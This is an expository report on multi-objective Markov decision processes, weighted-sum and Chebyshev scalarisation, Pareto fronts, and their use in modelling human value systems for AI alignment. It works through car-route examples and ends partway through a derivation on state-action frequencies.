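# Multi-objective Markov decision processes as models of competing values, and the limits of weighted sums

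## Background: decisions with more than one reward

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step and pursues several objectives at once. After each action, the agent receives a list of numerical rewards, one per objective, instead of the single reward in an ordinary Markov decision process. Engineers use MOMDPs to plan how to operate reservoirs, wind farms and traffic systems. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people want, have recently also used them to represent conflicts between human values such as safety, fairness and sustainability.

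### Decisions with a single reward

The ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) goes back to Richard Bellman's work of the 1950s. A car trip illustrates its parts. The example comes from *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), which develops methods for inferring people's priorities from their choices.

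The states of the process are the road segments the car can be on. The actions are the turns the driver can take at the end of a segment. A transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. In the car trip these probabilities are all 0 or 1, since the car always ends up on the road it turns into, but the model also covers actions with uncertain results. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function assigns a number to each step. Here that number is minus the time the segment takes, so a slow road gets a lower reward than a fast one. The designer also specifies a probability distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that sets how much later rewards count.

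The return is the total of the rewards along the way, with each later reward shrunk by a further factor of γ:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Suppose the route through the city has three segments, with rewards of −0.5, −0.7 and −0.6 for the time they take. Without discounting (γ = 1), which is usual for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, the return is −1.8. With γ = 0.9 it is −1.616, because later segments weigh less. In tasks that never end, a discount factor below 1 keeps the sum finite.

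A policy gives, for each state, the probability that the agent takes each action. The same policy can produce different returns on different runs, because the transitions or the policy itself may be random. Policies are therefore usually judged by their expected return, which is the average over all possible runs. Expected returns are single numbers, so from a given starting point, one of any two policies is better or they tie. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected return.

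### From a number to a vector

The driver may care about fuel as well as time. The city route is short but congested, and the car burns a lot of fuel on it. The highway takes slightly longer, but the car burns much less. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues score both routes on efficiency (minus a time penalty) and sustainability (minus a fuel penalty). The scores are (−1.8, −2.0) for the city route and (−2.1, −1.2) for the highway.

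An MOMDP is an MDP whose reward function returns a vector of this kind, with one entry for each of $d \geq 2$ objectives. States, actions, transitions and discounting stay as they were. Adding up the reward vectors entry by entry and averaging over runs gives the return vector of a policy π:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma \mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2 \mathbf{r}_3 + \dots\right]$$

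The letter V stands for "value", a word with two senses in this literature. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn policies by trial and error, the "value" of a policy is its expected return. In work on ethics and alignment, a value is something people care about or, in the definition that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adopt, an abstract concept that guides behaviour. Papers that apply MOMDPs to human values need both senses. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) write of the "vector value" of a policy and, within a page or so, of conflicting "values" such as personal freedom and societal harmony. From here on, this report uses "value" only in the human sense and uses "return vector" for what many papers call the value vector.

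With vectors, the complete ranking of policies disappears. The city beats the highway on time and loses to it on fuel, and nothing in the model settles which of the two is better. Some comparisons do survive, though. Two invented routes, a ring road and a back road, make this visible:

| | Route | Efficiency | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | City | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| 2 | Ring road | −2.0 | −1.7 |
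| 3 | Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 |
| 4 | Back road | −2.3 | −1.5 |

The back road is slower than the highway and burns more fuel, so a driver who prefers less time and less fuel has no reason to take it, whatever their priorities. One policy Pareto-dominates another when its return vector is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. The highway therefore dominates the back road. The city route uses more fuel than the back road, so it does not dominate it. The ring road does not dominate it either, but one dominating alternative is enough to rule out a policy.

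A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, so any improvement on one objective would worsen another. Of these four routes, the city, the ring road and the highway are Pareto-optimal, and their return vectors, points 1 to 3, make up the Pareto front. Each step along the front from the city to the highway takes longer but saves fuel. The front rules out the fourth route, but choosing among the other three requires information about priorities that the rewards do not contain.

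### Turning the vector back into a number

The usual way to supply that information is a scalarisation function, often called a utility function, which turns a return vector into a single number. All policies can then be ranked again, and the best policy is the one with the highest score. The function can take almost any form. For instance, a cautious planner might score each policy by its worst objective. Most work firmly requires only that the function be monotonic, meaning that a gain on one objective with no loss on the others never lowers the score.

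Linear scalarisation is the simplest choice. It gives each objective a fixed non-negative weight, with the weights normally summing to 1, and scores a policy by the weighted sum

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = w_1 V_1^{\pi} + \dots + w_d V_d^{\pi}.$$

With equal weights the city scores −1.9, the ring road −1.85 and the highway −1.65, so the driver takes the highway. With a weight of 0.8 on efficiency and 0.2 on sustainability, the scores become −1.84, −1.94 and −1.92, so the driver goes through the city. The driver switches from the highway to the city when the weight on efficiency passes 8/11, or about 0.73.

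Much of the appeal of weighted sums is computational. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, spell out why. A weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums, and the same holds for averages, so

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma \mathbf{r}_2 + \dots\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_1) + \gamma (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_2) + \dots\right].$$

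With a weighted sum, the designer can apply the weights to the reward at each step, which yields an ordinary MDP, and run any standard algorithm on it. Other scalarisation functions do not allow this. Suppose the score is the smaller of two totals, and an agent collects (3, 0) on one step and (0, 3) on the next. The totals are (3, 3), so the score is 3, but scoring each step separately and adding the results gives 0 + 0 = 0. Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward plus the return from there on, and the score cannot be split this way. Weighted sums, however, have a well-known failure on Pareto fronts that are not convex.

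A weighted sum reduces the problem to an ordinary MDP, but Roijers and colleagues give cases where converting the reward vector to a single reward is impossible, impractical or unhelpful. They are answering the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. A transport authority, for example, may want to trade commuting time against pollution when the price of pollution credits changes daily. It can compute the best policy for every possible price in advance and look up the right one each morning. A committee deciding on a railway line that would spoil a view may be unable to put a number on the view but still able to choose between finished plans. And where the weights are known but the scalarisation is not linear, the converted problem can be harder to solve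 than the original.

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, criticise how engineers design a single reward in practice. An engineer picks penalties and bonuses, trains the agent, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. This search is partly blind, and it lets the engineer decide a trade-off that should be decided by, say, the government that owns the reservoir. A single reward also hides the reasons for a decision. If a robot breaks a vase, its owner can learn from a single score only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451 points. Separate scores could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point, a reason the owner can dispute. Hayes and colleagues also cite two studies on engaging a wet clutch quickly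 and smoothly. The earlier one used a single reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several scalarisation functions with different settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the earlier study's.

### Policies that choose at random

A deterministic policy fixes one action in each situation, while a stochastic policy may choose at random with set probabilities. The distinction matters a good deal when there are several objectives, but hardly at all in an ordinary MDP, where some deterministic policy always achieves the highest expected return.

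Suppose the driver tosses a fair coin every morning to decide between the city and the highway. The return vector of this policy is the midpoint of the two routes' return vectors, (−1.95, −1.6), which is better on both objectives than the ring road's (−2.0, −1.7). The ring road is Pareto-optimal among the deterministic policies, but it no longer is once the driver may randomise. Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal therefore depends on which other policies the designer allows.

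The midpoint is an average, however, and each trip is either fast with high fuel use or slow with low fuel use. This is no drawback for a commuter who looks at the monthly total, but it can be in medicine. Roijers and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues both use medical treatment as their example of a decision where tossing a coin may be unacceptable, regardless of its effect on the averages.

Memory can sometimes substitute for randomness in a policy. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from a 1982 paper by D. J. White, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, always taking the third option gives a return vector of (10, 10). Tossing a fair coin between the other two each time gives (15, 15) on average. Alternating between them, starting with (3, 0), gives about (15.8, 14.2). This alternating policy is deterministic but not stationary,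 since the action depends on the time step as well as the state. Claims about what deterministic policies can achieve therefore need checking to see whether they cover policies with memory or only stationary ones.

### Where the framework came from

Pareto optimality is much older than the MDP. Köksalan (2018), in *Multiple Criteria Decision Making*, dates it to the economists Francis Edgeworth in 1881 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1896, and Ehrgott (2012) quotes several textbooks that credit one or both of them. Steuer and Zionts, in *Short MCDM History*, go back further, to Benjamin Franklin. He allegedly settled important questions by informally trading off considerations, listing the arguments for and against on two sides of a sheet and striking out those of about equal importance.

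Operations researchers combined the two ideas around 1980. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, cite papers by Furukawa (1980), White (1982) and Wakuta (1995) among the early work. They add an algorithm that lists every Pareto-optimal (in their term, "efficient") deterministic policy of a process with a fixed number of steps.

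The AI literature on the subject was growing but scattered when Roijers and colleagues drew it together in a survey published in 2013. They argued that the right kind of solution depends on whether the user needs one policy or a set to choose from, whether the scalarisation is linear or only monotonic, and whether randomising is allowed. Many authors had assumed that they should compute the Pareto front, but on their view the full front is necessary only when the user needs a set of policies, the scalarisation may be non-linear and every policy must be deterministic.

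Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) applied the framework to aligning AI with human values in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*. They examined ethical, legal and safety-based proposals for keeping AI beneficial and found that each requires decisions to take several potentially conflicting factors into account. They argued that maximising the expectation of a single utility gives too little support for such decisions, and proposed combining a vector of utilities with non-linear rules for selecting actions, rather than using a weighted sum. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) later argued for vector rewards against the hypothesis that a single reward is enough to produce intelligence.

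By 2024 it had become routine to translate human values into objectives. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues give each value its own objective in the reward function, but they caution that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, typically two to four, while the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values would require ten. Some of the most recent work returns to weighted sums. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a person's priorities among values by a set of weights, and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to simulated societies whose members share one reward vector but differ in their weights.

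## How a reward vector and weights represent a value system

Two drivers can agree on how much fuel they would use on each road and still disagree about which road to take. In the model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, the reward vector represents how well each course of action serves each value, which the drivers agree on. They disagree on the weights, which represent how much each value matters.

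### From value labels to a ranking

The model starts from a list of value labels, which in the car trip are efficiency and sustainability. A label like "sustainability" could refer to fuel, noise or wear on the road. An alignment function defines what each label means in a particular domain by giving every option a number for how well it serves that value. In the car trip, these numbers are the time and fuel scores.

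The alignment functions for all $m$ values together form the grounding. For an option $e$, the grounding returns a list of numbers:

$$G(e) = \left(A_1(e), \dots, A_m(e)\right)$$

The vector is (−1.8, −2.0) for the city route and (−2.1, −1.2) for the highway. Options can also be the social outcomes of government policies. In step-by-step decisions, the options are trajectories, which are sequences of an agent's states and actions.

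An action's reward for each value can depend on circumstances. One test case is a simulated high-rise fire with two values, professionalism (following good firefighting practice) and proximity (saving as many lives as possible). Evacuating the occupants scores well on proximity, but it can score poorly on professionalism if the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building's condition.

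A value system is an agent's ranking of the options in the light of these numbers. The ranking must cover all the options, it must not go round in circles, and it may contain ties. The definition does not require a formula. A value system function is a formula that reproduces the ranking, by combining the alignments into one score that is higher for one option than for another exactly when the agent prefers it:

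$$\text{score}(e) = f\left(A_1(e), \dots, A_m(e)\right)$$

Many functions can represent the same value system. Doubling every score, for example, leaves the order as it was.

Suppose a driver gives efficiency twice as much weight as sustainability, so that $f(x, y) = 2x + y$. The city then scores −5.6 and the highway −5.4, so the driver takes the highway even though the city is better on efficiency. The city's lead of 0.3 on efficiency becomes 0.6 after weighting, which is less than its deficit of 0.8 on sustainability. The city wins only if the efficiency weight is more than 0.8/0.3 = 8/3 times the sustainability weight, which is why the choice switches when efficiency has 8/11 of the total weight.

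### Three assumptions

Up to this point $f$ could be any function. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make three assumptions to apply the model to sequential decisions:

1. Additivity: the alignment of a trajectory with a value is the sum of a reward for each state and action along the way, $A_i(\tau) = \sum_t R_i(s_t, a_t)$.
2. Linearity: the value system function is a weighted sum of the alignments, with no negative weights.
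3. Rational choice: agents choose the trajectories that score highest, and other considerations only break ties.

Additivity is natural for time and fuel, because the total for a trip is the sum of the amounts for its segments. Fairness, which in some settings means an equal distribution of workload, is harder to express as a sum. Whether it is fair to give a worker one more task depends on how much everyone has already done. A single-step reward can capture this only if the state includes a running tally of past work.

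Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that linearity is strict and limits the value systems an agent can have, but they point out that it allows compensation, as when the highway's fuel savings make up for its longer travel time. Because weights cannot be negative, an agent can be indifferent to a value but cannot want to work against it, so the model cannot represent someone who enjoys polluting.

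Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume rational choice only in the sense that an artificial agent that calculates weighted sums can reproduce the decisions people reach. They do not assume that people calculate these sums themselves, and they cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that fast intuitions drive most moral judgements.

### Why each set of weights gives an ordinary MDP

With one additive reward per value, the decision problem is an MOMDP. Linearity then allows the designer to apply the weights at each step instead of at the end. The city route shows this with the weights (2, 1) and some invented figures for its three segments:

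| City route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Segment 2 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Segment 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Total | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |

Weighting the two totals gives −5.6, and so does adding up the weighted rewards.

The weighted sum also preserves averages. Tossing a fair coin between the city and the highway scores −5.5 with these weights, the average of −5.6 and −5.4. Each set of weights therefore gives one ordinary MDP, with the same states, actions and transitions as the MOMDP and the single reward $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{R}(s, a)$. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues sum rewards over a fixed number of steps without discounting. A designer who discounts must use the same factor for every value, or the relative weights would change over time.

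Hayes and colleagues note that under a weighted sum, each set of weights has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, so neither memory nor randomness can raise the score. In White's example, alternating between rewards of (3, 0) and (0, 3) gives a return vector of about (15.8, 14.2), while always taking (3, 0) gives (30, 0). With equal weights, both policies score 15. Reducing the problem to an ordinary MDP makes it easy to solve, but it also removes any reason to prefer the balanced result.

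### What a weight means

Hayes and colleagues define a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective contributes to the score, so the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. A driver with weights (2, 1) on efficiency and sustainability will give up one unit of efficiency for more than two units of sustainability. This rate is the same on short and long trips, and it does not depend on how much fuel the driver has already saved. The most natural case is one where every objective is a quantity of some good that the user buys or sells on an open market, because the weights are then the prices.

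A weight does not indicate how much of each value the agent will achieve. If the driver's efficiency weight rises from 0.5 to 0.7 of the total, the route stays the same, but at 0.75 the driver switches to the city and burns far more fuel. Hayes and colleagues make a similar point about power plants, where an engineer cannot expect to double the output by doubling the reward for it.

The exchange rate also depends on the units. Suppose the example measures time in units of ten minutes, and someone switches to units of five minutes. The efficiency scores double to −3.6 for the city and −4.2 for the highway, although the roads have not changed. With the weights (2, 1), the city now scores −9.2 and the highway −9.6, so the driver goes through the city. Halving the efficiency weight to 1 restores the original choice. So "efficiency is twice as important as sustainability" has no definite meaning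 until someone specifies the units.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn about this dependence, but prove that two transformations preserve the ranking of trajectories under every set of weights. One multiplies the alignments with all the values by the same positive factor. The other adds the same constant to a value's total for every trajectory. Rescaling one value alone can change the ranking, as the change of time units shows.

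A common remedy is to put the rewards on similar scales. In their experiment with part of Shanghai's road network, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide each type of cost by its highest value for any path. The weights then apply to fractions of a worst case, which makes them easier to interpret. But this is still a choice of units. Adding one slow road to the map could change the worst case for time but not for fuel, and the same weights would then imply a different exchange rate between minutes and litres.

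Time and fuel have market prices that could serve as a common measure. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue that moral objectives typically have no common cardinal scale, on which the sizes of differences can be compared. Any combined reward then depends on the scales the designer happened to use, and the choice among Pareto-optimal policies remains underdetermined. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) introduces algorithms for the related problem of balancing reward functions whose scales are incomparable, and demonstrates them on sequential versions of moral dilemmas. Such methods replace an arbitrary choice of scale with an explicit procedure, but someone still has to justify that procedure.

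### One grounding, many sets of weights

Members of a society may differ both in what they mean by a value and in how much they care about it. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* assumes a near-consensus on meanings, so all members share one grounding and differ only in their weights. The paper cites medicine as a domain where such a consensus exists, and the World Values Survey as evidence that people's priorities vary between countries.

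People in the same society also tend to resemble one another, so the model sorts them into groups. The value system of a society has three parts: a shared reward vector $\mathbf{R}$, one set of weights $\mathbf{w}_l$ for each group $l$, and an assignment of every person to a group. A member of group $l$ acts on the reward $\mathbf{w}_l \cdot \mathbf{R}$. Adding groups lets the model match individuals more closely but makes its description of the society less concise.

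Suppose three groups of drivers give efficiency 80%, 60% and 50% of the total weight. The 80% group drives through the city and the other two take the highway. Nobody could tell the 60% and 50% groups apart by watching them choose between these two routes, which is one difficulty in learning weights from behaviour.

Comparing weights between people makes sense only if they share the grounding. If one driver understands sustainability as less noise, a weight based on fuel scores will mix up what the driver means by the word with how much the driver cares about it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that a consensus need not exist. Fairness, for instance, can mean either a balance of give and take or an equal workload. Two people who disagree about the meaning may appear to have different priorities even if fairness matters equally to both.

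### What a fixed exchange rate leaves out

Many familiar preferences do not fit a weighted sum. A driver with a meeting at nine may not care whether she arrives ten or twenty minutes early, but she cares a great deal about not being five minutes late. A weighted sum cannot represent this threshold, because it gives every minute the same weight before and after nine. It cannot represent diminishing returns either, because if the first litre of fuel saved matters more than the tenth, no single weight is right for both.

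A value system can also give some values strict priority over others. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, discuss a model by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that puts values in a lexicographic order. The agent maximises its reward on the highest value first and uses lower values only to break ties. A driver who ranks efficiency first takes the city route however much fuel the highway saves. For the two routes in the example, any efficiency weight above 8/11 leads to the same choice. But with any efficiency weight below 1, the driver would choose the highway if it were clean enough, so a weight can reproduce a strict priority only within a limited range of options.

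Values can also interact. Comfort may be worth something only if the trip is safe, but in a weighted sum enough comfort makes up for any amount of danger. The weights are also the same in every state, although a driver going to a hospital cares more about time than the same driver on a Sunday outing. A designer can get around this by including the emergency in the state and raising the time penalty there, but that puts the change of priorities into the grounding, which was supposed to record only what the values mean and to be the same for everybody.

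How much this matters depends on the application. Wind farm operators want high power output and little wear on the turbines, and engineers often combine the two in a weighted sum based on the operators' expertise. Hayes and colleagues expect that the operators' real preferences are non-linear. A policy trained on a weighted sum could then put more stress on the turbines than the operators would accept, shortening the components' life and raising maintenance costs. Weighted sums also have a limit that doesn't depend on people's preferences, because some Pareto-optimal options, such as the ring road, don't have the highest weighted sum under any weights.

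### Who sets the weights, and when

Someone has to choose the weights, either before the agent is trained or afterwards. Hayes and colleagues distinguish six scenarios, which also apply to preferences that are not linear:

| Scenario | User's preferences | Result of training | Choice of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known utility function | Known in advance | One policy | Settled before training |
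| Interactive decision support | Uncertain, but the agent asks about them during training | One policy | Follows from the user's answers |
| Unknown utility function | Explicit only after training | A set of policies | Follows from the utility function once it is known |
| Decision support | Never written down | A set of policies | The user picks a policy directly |
| Dynamic utility function | Change over time | A set of policies | The system switches when preferences change |
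| Review and adjust | Uncertain and may change | A set of policies | The user picks one, reviews it and may pick again |

For weighted sums, it is enough to compute a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every possible choice of weights. In the car trip, this set consists of the city and highway routes. Choosing a route for a driver with new weights requires no further training, since the two routes' scores can simply be compared. A finite convex coverage set always exists if there are finitely many states and actions.

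Fixing the weights in advance is simpler and gives the agent one clear target. This is reasonable if the weights are prices, but harder to defend when many people have a stake. Vamplew and colleagues warn that a single utility function for everyone may represent only the population's average preferences and neglect minority views. Averaging can even lead to a choice that most people oppose. If three residents give efficiency 80%, 80% and 50% of the weight, the average is 70%, which selects the highway, although the two residents who chose 80% prefer the city.

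Computing a set of policies first lets people choose between results instead of weights. Stakeholders can consult on the finished policies or vote on them, though Vamplew and colleagues note that this takes time and has the known problems of voting systems. They also describe an agent by Harland and colleagues (2023) that switches between policies itself. It observes the user's reaction after each action, and if the user seems displeased, it apologises, updates its estimate of the user's preferences and selects a different policy.

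Whether a society needs to agree depends on the decision. A navigation service can offer each group of drivers its own route, so the model with several groups has one policy per group. But a reservoir has only one water level, so farmers who want water for irrigation and residents who fear floods must settle on a single policy.

The decision about what to include in the reward vector limits even a free choice at the end. Hayes and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls city traffic and treats pollution as one objective. After training, a map shows high pollution around a school. Changing the weights cannot express a preference for cleaner air there in particular, so the designers have to split the objective into overall pollution and pollution near sensitive places, then retrain the agent.

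### Are moral reasons quantities?

Some critics object to adding up moral considerations at all. Knoks and Slavkovik examine reinforcement learning using metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies concepts such as "right", "good" and "reason" across morality and other domains. They argue that a single reward is a poor model of a reason, because there are usually several reasons for and against an action, and they come in different kinds. They conclude that we should expect reasons to be "something more than mere numbers, which can always be ...".

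In their view, a reward vector partly answers this objection because each component can represent a different moral reason. Their example is someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner but comes across a drowning child. Saving the child is clearly right, but the promise still matters, which explains why the rescuer feels the need to apologise afterwards. In an MOMDP, the broken promise can remain visible as a low entry in the return vector, but not in the weighted sum, which is all the agent uses to choose.

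They also object that the lexicographic model fixes the relative importance of values for all situations. The child's welfare outweighs the promise here, but most philosophers accept that a promise can matter more than someone's welfare in other situations. Weighted sums are less rigid because the amounts at stake count as well as the ranking of the values, so an important promise can outweigh a trivial benefit to the child. But the exchange rate between the two values is still the same in every situation, so the objection is weaker but still applies.

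Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, raises a different concern, about how rewards settle conflicts. A robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the river and drown unless the robot rescues them. Someone on the bridge may block the robot's way, and the robot could push that person in. Suppose the designer sets a reward of −10 for pushing someone off and +6 for each rescue. If one person is drowning, pushing someone off to reach them scores −4 in total, so the robot waits. If two are drowning, it scores +2, so the robot pushes. The robot's choice follows from numbers chosen for other reasons, so the designer may never have considered whether saving two people justifies pushing someone off the bridge.

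Dargasz proposes explicit rules that link facts to obligations, such as the presence of a drowning person to a duty to rescue, and a priority order for resolving conflicts. The agent learns the rules and their order from corrections to its decisions in particular cases. This makes it easier to inspect how the agent resolves a conflict, but the objection about context that Knoks and Slavkovik raise against fixed rankings of values could also be raised against a fixed priority between duties.

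Dargasz also argues that reward-based methods commit their designers to consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an action determine whether it is right. Some philosophers reply that any ethical theory can be restated in terms of consequences. If so, numerical rewards would exclude no ethical theory. Dargasz notes that this claim about restatement is highly contested.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe their model as "fundamentally consequentialist or utilitarian" and write that neither ethical imperatives nor virtues govern the choice between options. The model represents norms only through their effects. For example, breaking a rule may lead to different states depending on whether someone catches and punishes the agent. They also accept that people may not reason in this way. They hypothesize that the model can represent the outcomes of human deliberation precisely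 enough for artificial agents to use, and they leave testing this in real-world settings to future work.

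## Theory: which trade-offs a weighted sum can select

In the car trip, the ring road is Pareto-optimal among the fixed routes, but no weights make it the best choice. The usual argument against weighted sums is that they cannot select options like this. How widely this argument applies depends on which policies the agent may use, especially whether it may choose at random.

### Sliding a line across the options

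Picture each route as a point on a plot, with efficiency on the horizontal axis and sustainability on the vertical axis, so that better routes lie further right and further up. The attainable set consists of the return vectors of all the policies open to the agent. For given weights, the points with the same score $c$ form a straight line:

$$w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2 = c$$

Increasing $c$ moves the line up and to the right without changing its slope. The best policies lie on the last line that still touches the attainable set. Changing the weights changes the slope, so the line may last touch the set in a different place. With three objectives the line becomes a plane, and with more than three it becomes a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent.

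A rubber band stretched around all the points would enclose their convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the points. The sliding line last touches the hull at a corner or along a straight edge. It never stops in the interior, because from there it can slide further and still touch the hull.

The city route still scores (−1.8, −2.0) and the highway (−2.1, −1.2), but there is now also a bypass that scores (−1.95, −1.7). The bypass is faster than the highway and burns less fuel than the city route, so all three are Pareto-optimal. If $w$ is the weight on efficiency and $1 - w$ the weight on sustainability, the bypass outscores the city route only when $w$ is below 2/3, and it outscores the highway only when $w$ is above 10/13, or about 0.77. No weight meets both conditions, so no weighted sum of these scores selects the bypass. At weights (8/11, 3/11), for example, the city route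 and the highway tie at −20.4/11, while the bypass scores −20.7/11.

On the plot, the bypass lies just below the straight segment that joins the other two routes. At the bypass's travel time, the segment is at −1.6 on sustainability and the bypass is at −1.7. A Pareto-optimal policy is supported if some set of weights makes it best, and unsupported otherwise. The city and the highway are supported, but the bypass is unsupported. Papers often call a Pareto front with unsupported policies non-convex.

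Someone may well want an unsupported option. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who can send equipment to one of three sites. Two sites each hold a single mineral, while the third holds both but less in total. The owner prefers the third because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. If that site is poor enough, no pair of mineral prices makes it the most valuable, so a weighted sum cannot reproduce the owner's choice.

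### Chebyshev scalarisation

Other scoring rules can select the bypass. Chebyshev scalarisation scores an option by its largest weighted shortfall from a reference point $\mathbf{p}$, which holds the best attainable level on each objective:

$$\text{score}(\mathbf{V}) = -\max_i \; w_i \,(p_i - V_i)$$

In the car trip the reference point is (−1.8, −1.2), a route as fast as the city and as clean as the highway. One natural choice of weights divides each shortfall by the range of that objective, which is 0.3 for efficiency and 0.8 for sustainability:

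| Route | Efficiency shortfall | Sustainability shortfall | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bypass | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Highway | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bypass wins because it has the smallest maximum. Dividing by the ranges is equivalent to using weights in the ratio 8 to 3, exactly the ratio at which the weighted sum ranks the bypass last. The two methods therefore use the same weights but different rules. The result does not depend on that exact ratio, since Chebyshev scalarisation selects the bypass for any efficiency weight between 5/8 and 16/19 of the total.

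The same construction works for every Pareto-optimal option $\mathbf{V}^*$. Setting each weight to $1/(p_i - V_i^*)$ gives $\mathbf{V}^*$ a weighted shortfall of exactly 1 on every objective. Any option whose largest weighted shortfall is 1 or less must be at least as good as $\mathbf{V}^*$ on every objective. If its return vector differed from $\mathbf{V}^*$, it would dominate $\mathbf{V}^*$, which is impossible because $\mathbf{V}^*$ is Pareto-optimal. (If $\mathbf{V}^*$ already reaches the best level on some objective, a slightly more optimistic reference point avoids dividing by zero.) Roijers and colleagues credit this result to Perny and Weng (2010). The argument does not use the shape of the attainable set, so it also holds when the set has dents.

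The plain formula is flawed because it counts only the largest shortfall. A slower version of the bypass, at (−1.98, −1.7), has the same largest shortfall as the bypass, 0.625, so the two tie even though the bypass dominates the slower version. Roijers and colleagues therefore also subtract a tiny multiple of the sum of all the weighted shortfalls, which breaks such ties in favour of the better option.

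Like Chebyshev scalarisation, a method that Pascoletti and Serafini published in 1984 can reach into dents. Ma, Xia and Zhang (2025) build on it in *Characterizing nonconvex boundaries via scalarization*. In its simplest form, the designer picks a starting point and a direction, then moves in that direction for as long as some attainable option is at least as good as the point reached on every objective. Starting from the worst levels, (−2.1, −2.0), and heading for the best ones, the designer can move 37.5% of the way with the bypass, but cannot move at all with the city or the highway. According to Ma and colleagues, the method improves on Chebyshev scalarisation because it works on the natural scale of the objectives and needs no tuning of weights. However, the designer must still choose a direction, which settles the trade-off much as the weights do.

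These rules give up the computational convenience of weighted sums, so experiments have to show how well agents can learn with them.

### Random choice fills the dents

The case for abandoning weighted sums is weaker if the agent may choose by coin toss. The fair coin toss that beat the ring road also dominates the bypass, since its average of (−1.95, −1.6) matches the bypass on time and beats it on fuel. An agent that can randomise therefore loses nothing when a weighted sum does not select the bypass.

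In any MOMDP, the agent can toss a biased coin before the first step to choose between two policies, then follow the chosen one to the end. The expected return vector is a weighted average of the two policies' return vectors, and varying the bias produces every point on the segment between them. So if random choice is unrestricted, the attainable set contains the segment between any two of its points, which means it is convex and has no dents.

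*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves the stronger result that, for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, the attainable set is a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. The corners come from deterministic stationary policies, and the agent can reach every point in the set without memory.

The proof describes a policy by how often it does each thing. For a policy π, the discounted state-action frequency of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

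$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \Pr{}^{\pi}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The frequencies of any policy satisfy a conservation law. The discounted time that the agent spends in a state $s'$ equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow from other states and from $s'$ itself:

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu(s,a)$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution over starting states and $P$ is the transition function. There is one such linear equation per state. Adding the equations shows that the frequencies sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the set of non-negative solutions is bounded and is therefore a polytope.

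Every solution also belongs to some policy. Given frequencies μ, let the agent in state $s$ take action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_b \mu(s,b)},$$

and let it do anything in states it never visits. Once these probabilities are fixed, the conservation law has only one solution for the time spent in each state, so the policy reproduces μ exactly. It follows that a stationary policy can match the frequencies of any policy, including one with memory.

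The last step connects frequencies to returns. The return on objective $i$ is a weighted total of the frequencies, with the rewards as coefficients:

$$V_i^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\, R_i(s,a)$$

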